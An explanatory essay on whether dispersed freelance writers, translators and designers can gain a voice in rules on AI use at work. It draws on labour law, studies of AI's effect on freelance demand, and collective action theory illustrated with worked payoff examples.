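# Can dispersed freelance workers gain a voice in AI governance?

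## Freelance work, AI governance and what a voice would be

AI governance consists of the rules and institutions that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its best-known part concerns the companies that develop large models. Another part covers ordinary work, including whether a publisher may run a novel through a translation model, whether an advertising agency must tell its client that AI generated an image, and who gets the credit and the fee when AI wrote the first draft. A deployment rule is a binding rule on when and how a business may use AI in a kind of work. It can be part of a contract, a collective agreement or a law. Freelancers, who sell work to several clients without being employed by any of them, have a large stake in these rules but seldom help write them.

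Three invented but ordinary freelancers will serve as examples. A copywriter produces product pages, adverts and email campaigns for six companies and charges by the piece. A literary translator works for three publishers, with a separate contract for each novel and a fee per word. A graphic designer makes logos, packaging and book covers for small businesses and quotes a price for each job. All three work from home. The copywriter has never met the other copywriters on a client's list, and does not know what they charge or whether the client still uses them. When a client starts using AI, the freelancer gets no redundancy notice. The client sends less work, or pays less for correcting a model's text than it used to pay for writing one. Displacement here means losing work, or pay for it, because a client uses AI to replace a person or reduce that person's part in the job.

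Freelancing is much more common in some of these trades than in others. According to *Writers and Authors*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, many writers are self-employed. Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, reports that the Bureau put the self-employed share of interpreters and translators at 32% in 2023. The careers site Vault puts the share for graphic designers at about 18% in an undated profile, so most American designers do have an employer. The official figures lack some of the most useful details. The Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* counts 73,900 jobs across both occupations in 2025 but gives no separate figure for people who translate novels, and Slator notes that the handbook omits the earnings of self-employed interpreters and translators.

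### Employees and freelancers in law

An employee works under an employer's direction for a wage. A freelancer is legally a very small business that sells a service. US law usually calls freelancers independent contractors, and EU law calls them solo self-employed persons. Most workplace protections apply only to employees.

Pay is the simplest case. American employees have a right to the federal minimum wage and overtime, but contractors do not, as Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department's Gig Worker Rule Clears White House Review* (2026) explains. A designer who underestimates a job and earns four dollars an hour has no wage claim against the client.

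Unions matter more for influence. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the US when they organize, and obliges their employer to bargain with the union they choose. The act excludes independent contractors, according to *Are You Covered?*, a page from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act. The exclusion doesn't stop the copywriter from joining an association of copywriters, but no client has to recognize the association or answer its letters, and a client who dislikes the letters can stop sending work. Antitrust law governs whether the members may agree on prices.

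In most of the US, an employer may dismiss somebody without giving a reason, though not for organizing a union. British employees can challenge an unfair dismissal, ordinarily after a qualifying period, which was two years when the government published *Employment status and rights* (2024). Freelancers have no job to be dismissed from, so a client can stop using them by not placing another order.

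Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor depends more on the facts of the work than on the label. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule on 19 November, effective from 22 January 2027, for deciding who counts as an employee under the federal wage law. Officials are to ask whether a person depends economically on the hiring company or is in business on their own account. The two main or "core" factors are how much control the company has over the work and how far the worker can make a profit or a loss through initiative or investment. Officials may also consider skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production, and they are to give actual practice more weight than what a contract would theoretically allow. The copywriter with six clients and a price list is a contractor on both core factors. A copywriter who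 has worked in one agency's chat channel five days a week for three years, on the agency's schedule and at the agency's rate, might not be.

Great Britain has a middle category, called "worker", with some of an employee's rights, including the minimum wage and the right to join a union. The British guidance gives the example of a courier who drives for several organisations but wears one firm's uniform, follows its route and can send a substitute only within limits. That courier is probably a worker, so having several clients does not by itself decide someone's status. The evidence is mixed for a literary translator, who negotiates the fee and chooses the hours but can't hand the novel to a friend, because the publisher wanted this translator in particular.

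Some workers gain employee status by showing that they were misclassified as contractors. The U.S. Department of Labor cites a group of port truck drivers who won that status, along with organizing and bargaining rights, in a settlement that the NLRB facilitated. The test for employee status differs from one law to another, and the department's new rule does not change classification under the National Labor Relations Act. This route is mostly closed to the three freelancers above because they really are in business for themselves.

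### Where rules on AI use come from

A single contract can include such a rule. A novelist can ask a publisher to promise not to issue a machine translation of the book without the novelist's agreement, and the Authors Guild, an association of American writers, offers similar model wording. The clause also protects translators, who don't sign it, but only as long as novelists keep asking for it. Freelancers' own contracts are more often the client's standard form, which they can accept or refuse but not negotiate.

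In collective bargaining, one body negotiates on behalf of many people, and the resulting collective agreement sets terms for all of them. The best-known example involving AI comes from Hollywood. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) reports that the Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 film and television writers, struck for five months in 2023 and won a contract with the major studios under which writers decide whether and how they use generative AI. These writers move from project to project much as freelancers do, so the case is a tempting model, but their legal position is different.

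Laws and regulations apply to everyone in a territory, whether or not they belong to a union. California's AB 2602, a 2024 statute, covers contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica of a person's voice or likeness in place of work the person would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable unless it describes the intended uses with reasonable precision or the person had a lawyer or union in the negotiation. This helps freelance voice actors but not the translator, because the statute doesn't treat prose style as a voice or likeness.

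AI developers' own policies can also affect freelance work. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 3 in 2023, it designed the system to decline requests for a picture in the style of a living artist. That restriction affected more commissions than any one illustrator's contract could, but OpenAI was free to change it. Such a policy limits what customers can do with the product without binding the developer, so it is not a deployment rule in the strict sense. The artists whose styles are at issue are not parties to it.

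### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that customers and members disappointed by a firm or an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or speak up, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, holds people back from leaving and so gives voice a better chance. Heins (2020), in an article on refugees, quotes Hirschman's definition of voice as an attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs", which includes protest meant to stir public opinion. Hirschman held that exit takes almost no effort or money where no loyalty is involved, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. He later softened this view, arguing that the effort can become a benefit, as it does for people who find taking part worthwhile in itself.

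Freelancers can easily leave a client. Under the British guidance, freedom to turn down a job is one of the marks of self-employment. Leaving works against a bad client but does little against a practice that every client adopts. If the translator leaves one publisher over machine-made drafts and the next publisher sends them too, the only option left is to leave the trade. The first publisher may hardly notice the loss if a model can do the work.

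Hirschman's scheme also fits freelancers a little awkwardly, because it was built around customers and members, and a freelancer is neither. An employee has a manager, staff meetings and perhaps a union, while the translator has only a commissioning editor's email address. For the question of who governs AI at work, it is therefore more useful to define voice more narrowly than Hirschman does, as a recognised way to influence a decision from inside, rather than leaving or merely complaining. "Recognised" means that the decision-maker has accepted, or a law has imposed, a procedure for taking people's views into the decision. An angry open letter is voice in Hirschman's sense, but in the narrow sense it becomes voice only if the publisher or the legislator agrees to talk.

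### Four degrees

Suppose a publisher plans to have an AI model draft translations of its crime novels and pay translators to correct them. The translators' voice in that decision could take four forms, each stronger than the last.

Hearing means that the translators may speak before the publisher decides, and the publisher owes them only attention. Public consultation on a law works similarly. The Department of Labor proposed its contractor rule in February 2026, received more than 16,000 comments over 60 days, and then went ahead with the rule, with modifications that included new worked examples on platform workers, truck drivers and farm labor contractors. Commenters improved the rule's detail but had no power to stop it.

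Notice means that the publisher must tell the translators that it is using a model, and where. Unlike a hearing, notice doesn't require the publisher to listen, but outsiders can check whether it was given, and they can hardly ever check whether a publisher listened. A translator who knows that a draft came from a model can refuse the job or charge more for it. Without notice, a right to speak is worth little, because translators may not know that there is anything to speak about.

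With bargaining, the publisher must negotiate with the translators' representative, so this is the first degree of voice at which silence or a polite refusal breaks a rule. It still doesn't guarantee a result. American labor law requires both sides to bargain in good faith, but neither has to agree or make a concession, and after a genuine deadlock an employer may generally impose its last offer. What the translators get therefore depends on what they can do to the publisher if talks fail.

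Consent means that the publisher cannot go ahead without the translators' agreement. The scope of this veto matters a great deal. A translator might hold one over the use of a model on a single book, or over the use of old translations as training material. The translators together might hold one over the whole plan, though that is much harder to obtain. The Hollywood writers' contract gives each writer something close to consent, but only over the writer's own use of AI.

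### What does not count as voice

Compensation is money for a loss or a use, and people can receive it without having had any say. If the publisher decides alone and then sends every translator a cheque, the translators are better off but have had no voice. People can also use a voice to obtain compensation. The Hollywood agreement contains both, since it guarantees writers full credit and pay when generative AI is involved and also leaves them the choice.

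In a lawsuit, claimants ask a court to apply existing law to something a company has done. If they win, they may get damages or an order for the company to stop, and the threat of losing may persuade the company to negotiate. But the court makes the decision, and only on questions the law allows it to decide. Winning doesn't give the claimants a continuing role in the company's decisions, whereas a settlement requiring the company to consult them in future would.

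The narrow definition differs most clearly from Hirschman's in how it treats publicity. A campaign that shames a games company out of using generated artwork has changed an outcome and should count as a result, but the company remains free to try again next year, when fewer people are watching.

An invented case can be used to test the definitions. A publisher surveys its translators about AI and then does not act on their answers. If the survey came before the decision and somebody with authority read the replies, the translators had a hearing, which is the weakest degree of voice, even though they did not get what they asked for. If the publisher had already signed the software contract, no reply could have made a difference, and the survey was public relations. The translators would find it hard to tell which had happened, and that is a fair reason to think little of hearings that carry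 no duty to give reasons.

In the other case, a client promises one illustrator never to use AI, which is more than most unions have obtained. If the promise is part of a contract, it is a deployment rule, and because the illustrator could release the client from it, it amounts to consent within that one relationship. If it is a friendly remark on the phone, it is goodwill, and a new marketing director may not honour it. Either way, the client can keep its word and still commission less. The promise is a good deal for one person, but it does little to govern AI in illustration because it gives the illustrator no say over what other clients do or what happens to other illustrators.

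### What a voice depends on

Beyond such private bargains, four conditions determine whether freelancers can get a voice and how strong it can be. First, they have to act together, though each bears the burden of organizing and all share the gain. Second, they need legal permission, because the law may treat a pricing agreement among small businesses very differently from an agreement among employees. Third, they need a particular body that has authority over the use of AI and must respond to them. The copywriter's six clients decide separately, and none of them represents the industry. Fourth, they need leverage, meaning something the other side loses if the group withholds its work, its permission or its political support. An illustrator's refusal to draw does a client little harm if a model can supply a usable picture the same afternoon, though refusing permission to train on the old drawings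 may hurt the model's developer rather more.

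## What AI has done to freelance writing, translation and design

The leverage freelancers gain by refusing work depends on how much of that work clients have already moved to AI, which varies considerably between trades.

The newest figures come from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients post projects and freelancers apply for them. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared the work clients posted there with what people do in ChatGPT. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing, such as blog posts and articles, fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Content writing's share of postings then fell from about 1.8% in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% a year later, a drop of nearly a third. Over the same year, art and illustration lost about a tenth of its share, graphic and presentation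 design lost hardly any, and video and animation grew from 8.6% of postings to 10%.

To see whether ChatGPT was connected to these shifts, Chin and colleagues used a language model to sort about 37,000 conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts into Upwork's categories. For each category, they divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. A high ratio means that the category's share of ChatGPT use was much larger than its earlier share of Upwork postings. Of the 63 categories, 43 fit a simple substitution pattern, in which categories with a high ratio lost share on Upwork and those with a low ratio gained it. Another 14 lost share although people rarely used ChatGPT for them, and six gained share although people used it heavily for them.

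The authors, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, describe these changes without making any claim about causes. The two sets of data don't follow the same clients, so they can't show whether a particular client stopped commissioning blog posts and started generating them. If content writing fell at more than twice the overall rate, postings overall fell too, and clients leave a marketplace for many reasons, including a weak economy or a cheaper rival.

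### Telling AI apart from a slump

Several earlier studies dealt with that problem by using difference-in-differences. The researcher picks a kind of work that AI does well and a kind that it does badly, and measures both before and after a release such as ChatGPT's on 30 November 2022. A general slump should hit both, so any extra fall in the work that AI does well is the estimate of AI's effect.

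Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, studied job postings on a large freelancing platform that they do not name. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding fell 21% relative to postings for data entry, audio services and video services, which they class as manual-intensive. After AI image generators were released, postings for image creation fell 17% relative to the same manual-intensive group.

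*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), a preprint covering 1.39 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023, counts postings per week and country and takes logarithms, so that differences convert into percentages. The average log count for writing fell from 2.23 to 1.74, a drop of 0.49. The three comparison groups dropped by 0.24, 0.07 and 0.07, or about 0.13 on average. Writing therefore fell by 0.36 more than the comparison groups. Since e^(−0.36) is about 0.70, it ended up with roughly 30% fewer postings than if it had moved with them.

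All of this assumes that the two kinds of work would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two moved in parallel before ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues dropped social media marketing and a few other fields because they had not, and left out translation because tools like Google Translate had been affecting it for years.

The comparison group can also bias the estimate in either direction. A client who saves money on copy may spend it on video, which raises demand in the comparison group and exaggerates the loss. But AI also does some data entry, which is in the comparison group too and lost share on Upwork in the newer figures, and that understates the loss.

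*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked individual freelancers rather than job postings. It used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less exposed occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others. The same comparison for designers and image editors showed declines of 2.1% and 5.2% after the image generator DALL·E 2 was released in April 2022. Because the results were nearly the same for two trades after different release dates, an unrelated slump is a less likely explanation.

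The 2% estimate is far smaller than the 21% one, and much of the gap probably comes from how the first study handled months without work, which are normal for most people on the platform. It used a mathematical transformation that can handle zeros, but the results can't be read as ordinary percentages when zeros are so common. The study's other estimates are easier to interpret. The chance that a writer started any new job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs, which combine to roughly 14% fewer jobs. The sample also includes only people with an active profile in April 2023, so it misses anyone who had already given up and closed their account.

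In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) studied more than three million postings up to September 2023 from another unnamed platform. They sorted the postings much more finely, into 116 clusters of skills. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each cluster as work that a language model could replace, complement or leave unaffected, and the researchers changed the labels they disagreed with. Postings in the twelve replaceable clusters fell by 7%, and by 25% relative to the unaffected clusters, because the rest of the market was growing. The decline was mostly in short jobs of one to three weeks.

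The finer categories show how uneven the damage was. Each figure below is the change in postings relative to that study's own comparison group.

| Kind of work | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Property descriptions and other real estate writing | −52% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Writing as a whole | −30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% | Teutloff and colleagues |
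| Graphic design | −18% | Demirci and colleagues |
| 3D modelling | −16% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Machine learning | +24% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Building AI chatbots | +179% | Teutloff and colleagues |

On the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, as few as a quarter of postings led to a job. *AI and Jobs* (2023), by Qiao and colleagues, looked instead at jobs that clients filled. These fell in markets where AI mainly displaced freelancers and rose in those where it mainly made them more productive. According to Teutloff and colleagues' summary of that study, translators had fewer jobs and lower pay, while web developers may have gained.

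The most direct evidence of where clients' money went comes from *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026). It used records from Ramp, Stevens's employer, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses. More than half of the firms that bought from freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there in the same quarter of 2025. Among the firms that had relied on the marketplaces most, each dollar drop in marketplace spending was accompanied by about three cents more spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the next most reliant group, the increase was 30 cents.

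These numbers need caution because Stevens picked firms that were buying in early 2022, and some firms in any such group will later stop for ordinary reasons, such as having finished a website. The marketplaces also sell programming and consulting. Still, the study's results point in the same direction as the others, and the three-cent figure, if anywhere near right, suggests that a copywriter would find it very hard to compete on price.

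AI's measured effects on ordinary employment are much smaller. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues of research up to autumn 2025, puts the effects in Denmark at under 1%, though it also cites a 13% cut in hiring of young workers at American firms that adopted AI. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by Hui and colleagues, offers a reason for the contrast. An employee's job includes emails, meetings, clients and other tasks. AI can take over some of them, and the contract is slow to change. A freelance commission is often a single task, and the client can stop ordering it at any time.

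### What freelancers report

Platform data leave out freelancers who find their work elsewhere, such as a literary translator who works for three publishers and has probably never bid for a job on Upwork. The main evidence on these freelancers comes from surveys.

The largest survey comes from Japan. According to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, the Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 answers from manga artists, illustrators and other creative professionals. Over the previous year, 12% had lost at least a tenth of their income because of generative AI, including 2.7% who had lost more than half. Most respondents (88.6%) saw AI as a threat to their livelihood. Those who had lost income said clients wanted shorter deadlines and lower fees, and often required them to use AI tools.

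British figures look worse. European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) summarises a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, whose members include translators and illustrators. Among the 787 respondents, 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators had already lost work to generative AI. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reported more recent figures from the Association of Illustrators in November. According to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, 46% of the 549 illustrators who responded had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32% in 2025.

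Respondents to the Japanese and British surveys chose themselves, so neither set of percentages measures the share of a trade that has lost work. Suppose translators who had lost work were twice as likely to fill in the Society of Authors' form as those who had not. A true share of 22% would then appear as 36%. A bigger sample doesn't remove this bias, so the 25,000 Japanese answers describe the respondents precisely but remain an uncertain guide to everyone else. The questions also differ, as the British surveys count the loss of a single commission, whereas the Japanese 12% had lost at least a tenth of a year's income.

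Respondents also have to guess at causes, because clients who stop getting in touch rarely explain why. An illustrator who has read a lot about AI may blame it for work lost to a budget cut. The illustrators' association attributed part of the trouble to the weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

Surveys are better at showing what kinds of pressure freelancers face. Among the illustrators, 62% had received AI-generated pictures in a client's brief or mood board, 36% had been asked by clients to trace, alter or redraw such pictures, and 31% had faced pressure to accept a lower fee. These pressures would not show up in a count of job postings, because the commissions still exist.

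In January 2026 five British organisations, including the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers and the actors' union Equity, published a joint report called *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of AI*. Isabelle Doran, who heads the Association of Photographers, described it as a collection of surveys they had been running for years, according to The Freelance's *'No means no'* (2026), an article from the London freelance branch of the National Union of Journalists. The report therefore adds little independent evidence to those surveys. The organisations timed it to reach the government before an official report on AI.

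In the photographers' own surveys, 58% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026 had lost commissioned work to generative AI, but the average loss in turnover rose from £14,000 to £35,000. Doran extrapolated the £35,000 average to £104 million for the association's 3,000 members and about £1.7 billion for the country's 50,000 professional photographers, while granting that not all of them were in the same position. The national total is probably too high, because the members are high-end photographers with an average turnover of £117,000. The median across the whole trade is about £38,000, so a £35,000 loss would be nearly all of a typical photographer's turnover. The rise between the two surveys is more informative than the total, provided that similar people answered both times.

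### The case for redistribution

Some researchers think the evidence shows work moving to different people more than disappearing. Chin and colleagues looked separately at Upwork postings where clients wanted AI skills or tools, or someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked around 41% more hours in the first three months. So AI-related projects are bigger but pay about the same per hour.

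It isn't clear that this helps copywriters, because the largest category of AI-related work is building chatbots and machine-learning models. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of AI-related postings for video production and marketing automation rose, while the share for AI-generated written content fell. Clients may also not be spending more on freelancers in total, even though some projects have higher budgets. In their published paper, Demirci and colleagues similarly reported that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, and that more freelancers competed for each one.

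Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) makes the most optimistic case. Adobe's researchers found that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300, and concluded that AI was redistributing creative work rather than replacing creative workers. Adobe has an interest in that conclusion because it sells Photoshop and other design software with generative AI built in.

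The 8% figure is too weak to support that conclusion. Adobe's researchers took the first count from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble postings, but used a different supplier, Revelio Labs, for the second because Indeed had changed its policy. The change of source could easily explain a gap of 800 postings. Seasonal differences may also have affected the counts, since one was taken in autumn and the other in spring. Adobe's interviews are more useful, and they partly contradict the headline. Several designers said they were doing fewer social media pieces because clients now made their own, while demand for important commercial work held steady.

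In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), the economics writer Joseph Politano calculated that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year, without a general recession. He warned that AI's role in these losses is very hard to prove. Media companies keep quiet about using it, partly to avoid a backlash and protect their copyrights.

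### Who loses, who gains

The kind of work a freelancer sells seems to matter more than how good the freelancer is. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, distinguishes standard skills, which are losing value, from complex expertise, whose holders adapt by using AI themselves. Hui and colleagues found that high earners and holders of Upwork's "Top Rated" badge fared no better than other freelancers, and perhaps worse.

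Experience does matter in some kinds of work. Teutloff and colleagues found that clients seeking novices and clients seeking veterans made similar cuts to work that AI can replace, but in complementary work, where AI helps the worker, demand for novices fell. They suggest that companies' own junior staff, now faster with AI, do what cheap freelancers used to do. If so, a young copywriter can't count on moving into AI-assisted work, because clients there have become choosier.

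Established freelancers can adapt more easily. Teutloff and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of a design contest site threatened by image generators, where weaker designers left and stronger ones took on more complex briefs. Moving to more complex work is harder for freelancers whose knowledge is specific to one field, such as literary translators.

Freelancers tend to see AI as replacing other people's work rather than their own. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, most of them students. Sixteen thought AI was replacing freelance work, but eleven of them said the harm fell on beginners, basic tasks or other trades. One web developer considered AI very bad for graphic design and content writing but saw plenty of demand for websites. Thirteen of the sixteen used AI themselves, partly to avoid being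 replaced.

Prices fell even where the work survived. One of Hasan's interviewees belonged to a circle of freelancers who had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, and now saw logos selling for one to three dollars. The interviewee blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites and AI. Another said that clients who offered less than the asking price told them, "I can do this with AI, too." That remark can push down the price even if the client never tries AI. Thirty interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show a kind of displacement that doesn't reduce the number of jobs.

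A third group of freelancers keeps its clients but loses its old work. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that AI is shifting freelancers from producing work to checking it. A client generates a draft, notices that it sounds machine-written or contains mistakes, and hires a person to repair it for less than the client once paid for an original. The freelancer then spends hours removing errors, which does little to build writing skill. Clients come to think anyone can do the repairs, so the fee drops again, and better models eventually produce drafts that need less repair.

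Translators know the first half of this well. Post-editing, or correcting machine translations, became a large part of their industry before ChatGPT existed. Clients pay less for it than for translating from scratch, though it can be harder because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is easy to miss. The second half is Rajpal's forecast, in a position paper that relies on interviews still under way. The larger Upwork budgets are some evidence against it, at least for freelancers who run a whole project. But demand for repair work does seem to be growing. Job listings for cleaning up AI output rose by 87%, according to a Guardian report cited in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026), and freelancers complained that clients underpay for this work.

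These groups would want different deployment rules. A translator who still gets whole novels might ask publishers to ban machine drafts. A translator who now earns a living correcting those drafts would lose their remaining income under a ban, and would gain far more from a minimum fee for post-editing. A designer who has moved into AI-generated video may want no rules at all.

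## Why freelancers find it hard to act together

Freelancers who want different rules on AI will struggle to campaign together, but even those who want the same rule can fail to. For example, a higher fee for correcting machine translations would benefit every translator, including those who did nothing to win it. This creates a collective action problem, because each translator does better by leaving the effort to others, even though all would gain by acting together.

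### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually do not organize to pursue a common interest, though social scientists had often assumed until then that they would. He started with shared goods, which are benefits that a group cannot withhold from any of its members. If a tariff keeps out imported wheat, every wheat farmer gets the higher price, whether or not they paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it. One farmer's dues are also very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. A farmer who cares only about income therefore keeps the money and hopes that others will pay, which economists call free riding. If most farmers reason this way, the organization can't pay for its lobbying and none of them get the tariff.

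Group size matters because it determines how much of the benefit goes to the person who made the effort. Suppose a translator could give up £1,000 of paid time to lobby for a change that would raise translators' total income by £5,000, shared equally. In a trade of three translators, the lobbyist would receive about £1,667, so lobbying would pay even if the other two did nothing, but in a trade of 1,000 the lobbyist would receive only £5. Members of a very small group also notice when one of them stops contributing, and can respond.

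Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, wrote that a group can act together if it is small or has "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Some of these amount to compulsion, such as a closed shop, where nobody can hold a job without joining the union. Others are benefits for members only. Doctors' and lawyers' associations offer journals, certification, referrals and insurance, and American farm organizations have deducted their dues from the rebates that farmers receive from associated cooperatives and insurers.

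A freelancers' association, like a union, can offer insurance and job referrals, but it can hardly enforce a closed shop, because no single employer controls access to the work. Olson also observed that educated and skilled workers have better access to selective incentives and usually organize first. That favours established literary translators over beginners who write product descriptions, although demand has fallen most for simple writing jobs. A beginner who has already lost most of their commissions has little work to withhold and little reason to pay dues in a trade they may soon leave.

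Distance also makes it harder to act together. Olson quoted Adam Smith's remark that country people, "dispersed in distant places, cannot easily combine together", whereas townspeople could. Olson thought this handicap had shrunk in rich countries as transport and communication improved. Online freelancers can reach each other in seconds, so if distance were the main obstacle, they should now be easy to organize.

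### One client and 1,000 translators

In an invented example of these incentives, a client has 1,000 translators and used to pay them 100 per job. It now offers them 40 per job to correct a machine's draft. If at least 700 refuse, the client can't meet its deadlines and restores the old rate. Those who refused then get 100, and those who accepted get 110, because they also earned a little during the dispute. If fewer than 700 refuse, those who refused get nothing and those who accepted get 40.

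What one translator should do depends on the other 999:

| Others who refuse | Payment for refusing | Payment for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 698 or fewer | 0 | 40 |
| Exactly 699 | 100 | 40 |
| 700 or more | 100 | 110 |

The translator gains by refusing only in the middle row, where their decision settles the outcome. Even a translator certain that at least 699 others will refuse should join them only if the chance that exactly 699 will is above one in seven, because refusing gains 60 in the middle row and loses 10 in the bottom one. The actual chance is much smaller. If each of the others has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the rest, exactly 699 will refuse less than 3% of the time. So 1,000 self-interested translators are likely to end up with 40 each, even though they would all prefer 100.

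Two problems cause this result. In the top row, the translator fears losing 40 by refusing when too few others join. A conditional pledge removes that risk because each translator's promise to refuse the new rate binds only once 700 people have signed. If only 650 sign, everyone is free to take the 40, so no one has lost anything by signing.

The pledge doesn't help in the bottom row, where the campaign succeeds anyway and a free rider earns 10 more than a refuser. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a subgroup may gain from acting even if only its own members contribute, but it can't punish the free riders by giving up without hurting itself. Here, the 700 refusers would lose their own 100 by giving up.

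A members-only benefit worth more than 10 after dues solves the second problem. Suppose the association gives insurance and contract advice worth 15 to translators who sign and keep their word. A refuser in a successful campaign then gets 115, against 110 for a free rider. The benefit would not be enough without the pledge, because a refuser in a failed campaign would get 15 instead of 40. With both, signing is the better choice in every row.

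Real campaigns are harder because the client deals with each translator privately, so the association may never learn who broke the pledge, and antitrust law may forbid a pledge about prices altogether. The client can also defeat the pledge by paying some translators not to sign. Before the pledge takes effect, it could promise 301 translators 120 each for staying out, which leaves at most 699 to sign, too few for it to take effect. It would then pay the others 40, for a total of 64,080, while restoring the old rate for everyone would cost 100,000.

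### A ceiling on what refusal can win

So far the client has needed translators. Now suppose it can publish the machine's draft uncorrected, which costs it L per job in complaints, refunds and lost readers. The client will never pay a translator more than L to avoid that loss, so even a group whose 1,000 members all refuse can't get more than L per job.

If using an uncorrected draft would cost the client 120 (L = 120), the client would still rather pay the old rate of 100, and a united group can win that rate back. If L is 60, the client would rather use the uncorrected draft than pay 100, so translators who insist on the old rate get nothing, even if they all hold out. The most they could win is 60, which is 20 more than the client's offer of 40. Acting together could have gained them 60 when L was 120, but a translator who joins a failed refusal loses 40 in either case.

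A better machine also raises the number of people who have to join, because it lowers L, the client's loss on each refuser's job. The threshold of 700 was an assumption, but one can be calculated from the client's costs. Giving in costs the client 100,000. Holding out costs it L for each translator who refuses and 40 for each one who doesn't. If L is 120, giving in becomes cheaper once more than 750 translators refuse. If L is 110, it takes 858, and if L is 100, the two options cost the same even if everyone refuses.

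L varies with the text and can change over time. A garbled sentence may cost the client a great deal in a medical leaflet but hardly anything in a hotel description. Better models lower L, and it might also fall if readers stop caring about errors. A law that made publishers label uncorrected machine translations would probably raise L, which is one reason for translators to put some effort into politics. The outcome of a negotiation depends on what the client believes L to be, which is why a client's mere mention of AI could push down an offer, as in Hasan's interviews.

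### Why firms combine more easily

The client in this example makes one decision, while the translators have to coordinate 1,000. The German sociologists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal analysed this imbalance in *Two Logics of Collective Action* (1980). Jacobin's *Why the Deck Is Stacked Against Workers Under Capitalism* (2025), a posthumous appreciation of Offe, summarises the argument that owners exercise power individually through their property rights, while workers have to organize to have any. A company can withdraw its money from a project without consulting other companies.

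Offe and Wiesenthal added that owners can merge their capital into one firm with one management, but workers remain separate people however large their union grows. Firms can also measure most of what they want in money, while workers care about pay, hours, health and pride in the work, among other things, and their union has to find a position that all of them can accept. The translators in the example above all want 100, but in a real association some would take 60 and others would refuse to work on machine output at any price.

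The two sociologists argued that members-only benefits are not enough to hold a union together. Strikes need people who are willing to act, and paying dues to get insurance does not make anybody willing. In their view, unions partly overcome free riding by building a shared identity, so that members stop seeing each meeting or lost day's pay as a sacrifice. Olson's theory can't explain this well, because it takes each person's interests as given.

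The law treats freelancers as businesses, but each business consists of one person's working hours, which can't be merged with anyone else's. An agency that employs twenty copywriters can refuse a bad contract on behalf of all of them, whereas twenty freelance copywriters would first have to persuade each other to refuse it.

### Ostrom's evidence

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought Olson's prediction was too bleak. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described Swiss villagers who had shared alpine pastures for centuries, and Spanish farmers who had shared irrigation water, without an outside authority running the system. Overuse by one person would have harmed the others. The users wrote their own rules, watched each other, and imposed penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

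Ostrom also reviewed laboratory experiments, which support the same conclusion. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Purely selfish players would put in nothing, but people typically start by contributing about half their money. Contributions then fall over repeated rounds, largely because many people stop giving when they see others free riding. Players who can talk face to face cooperate much more.

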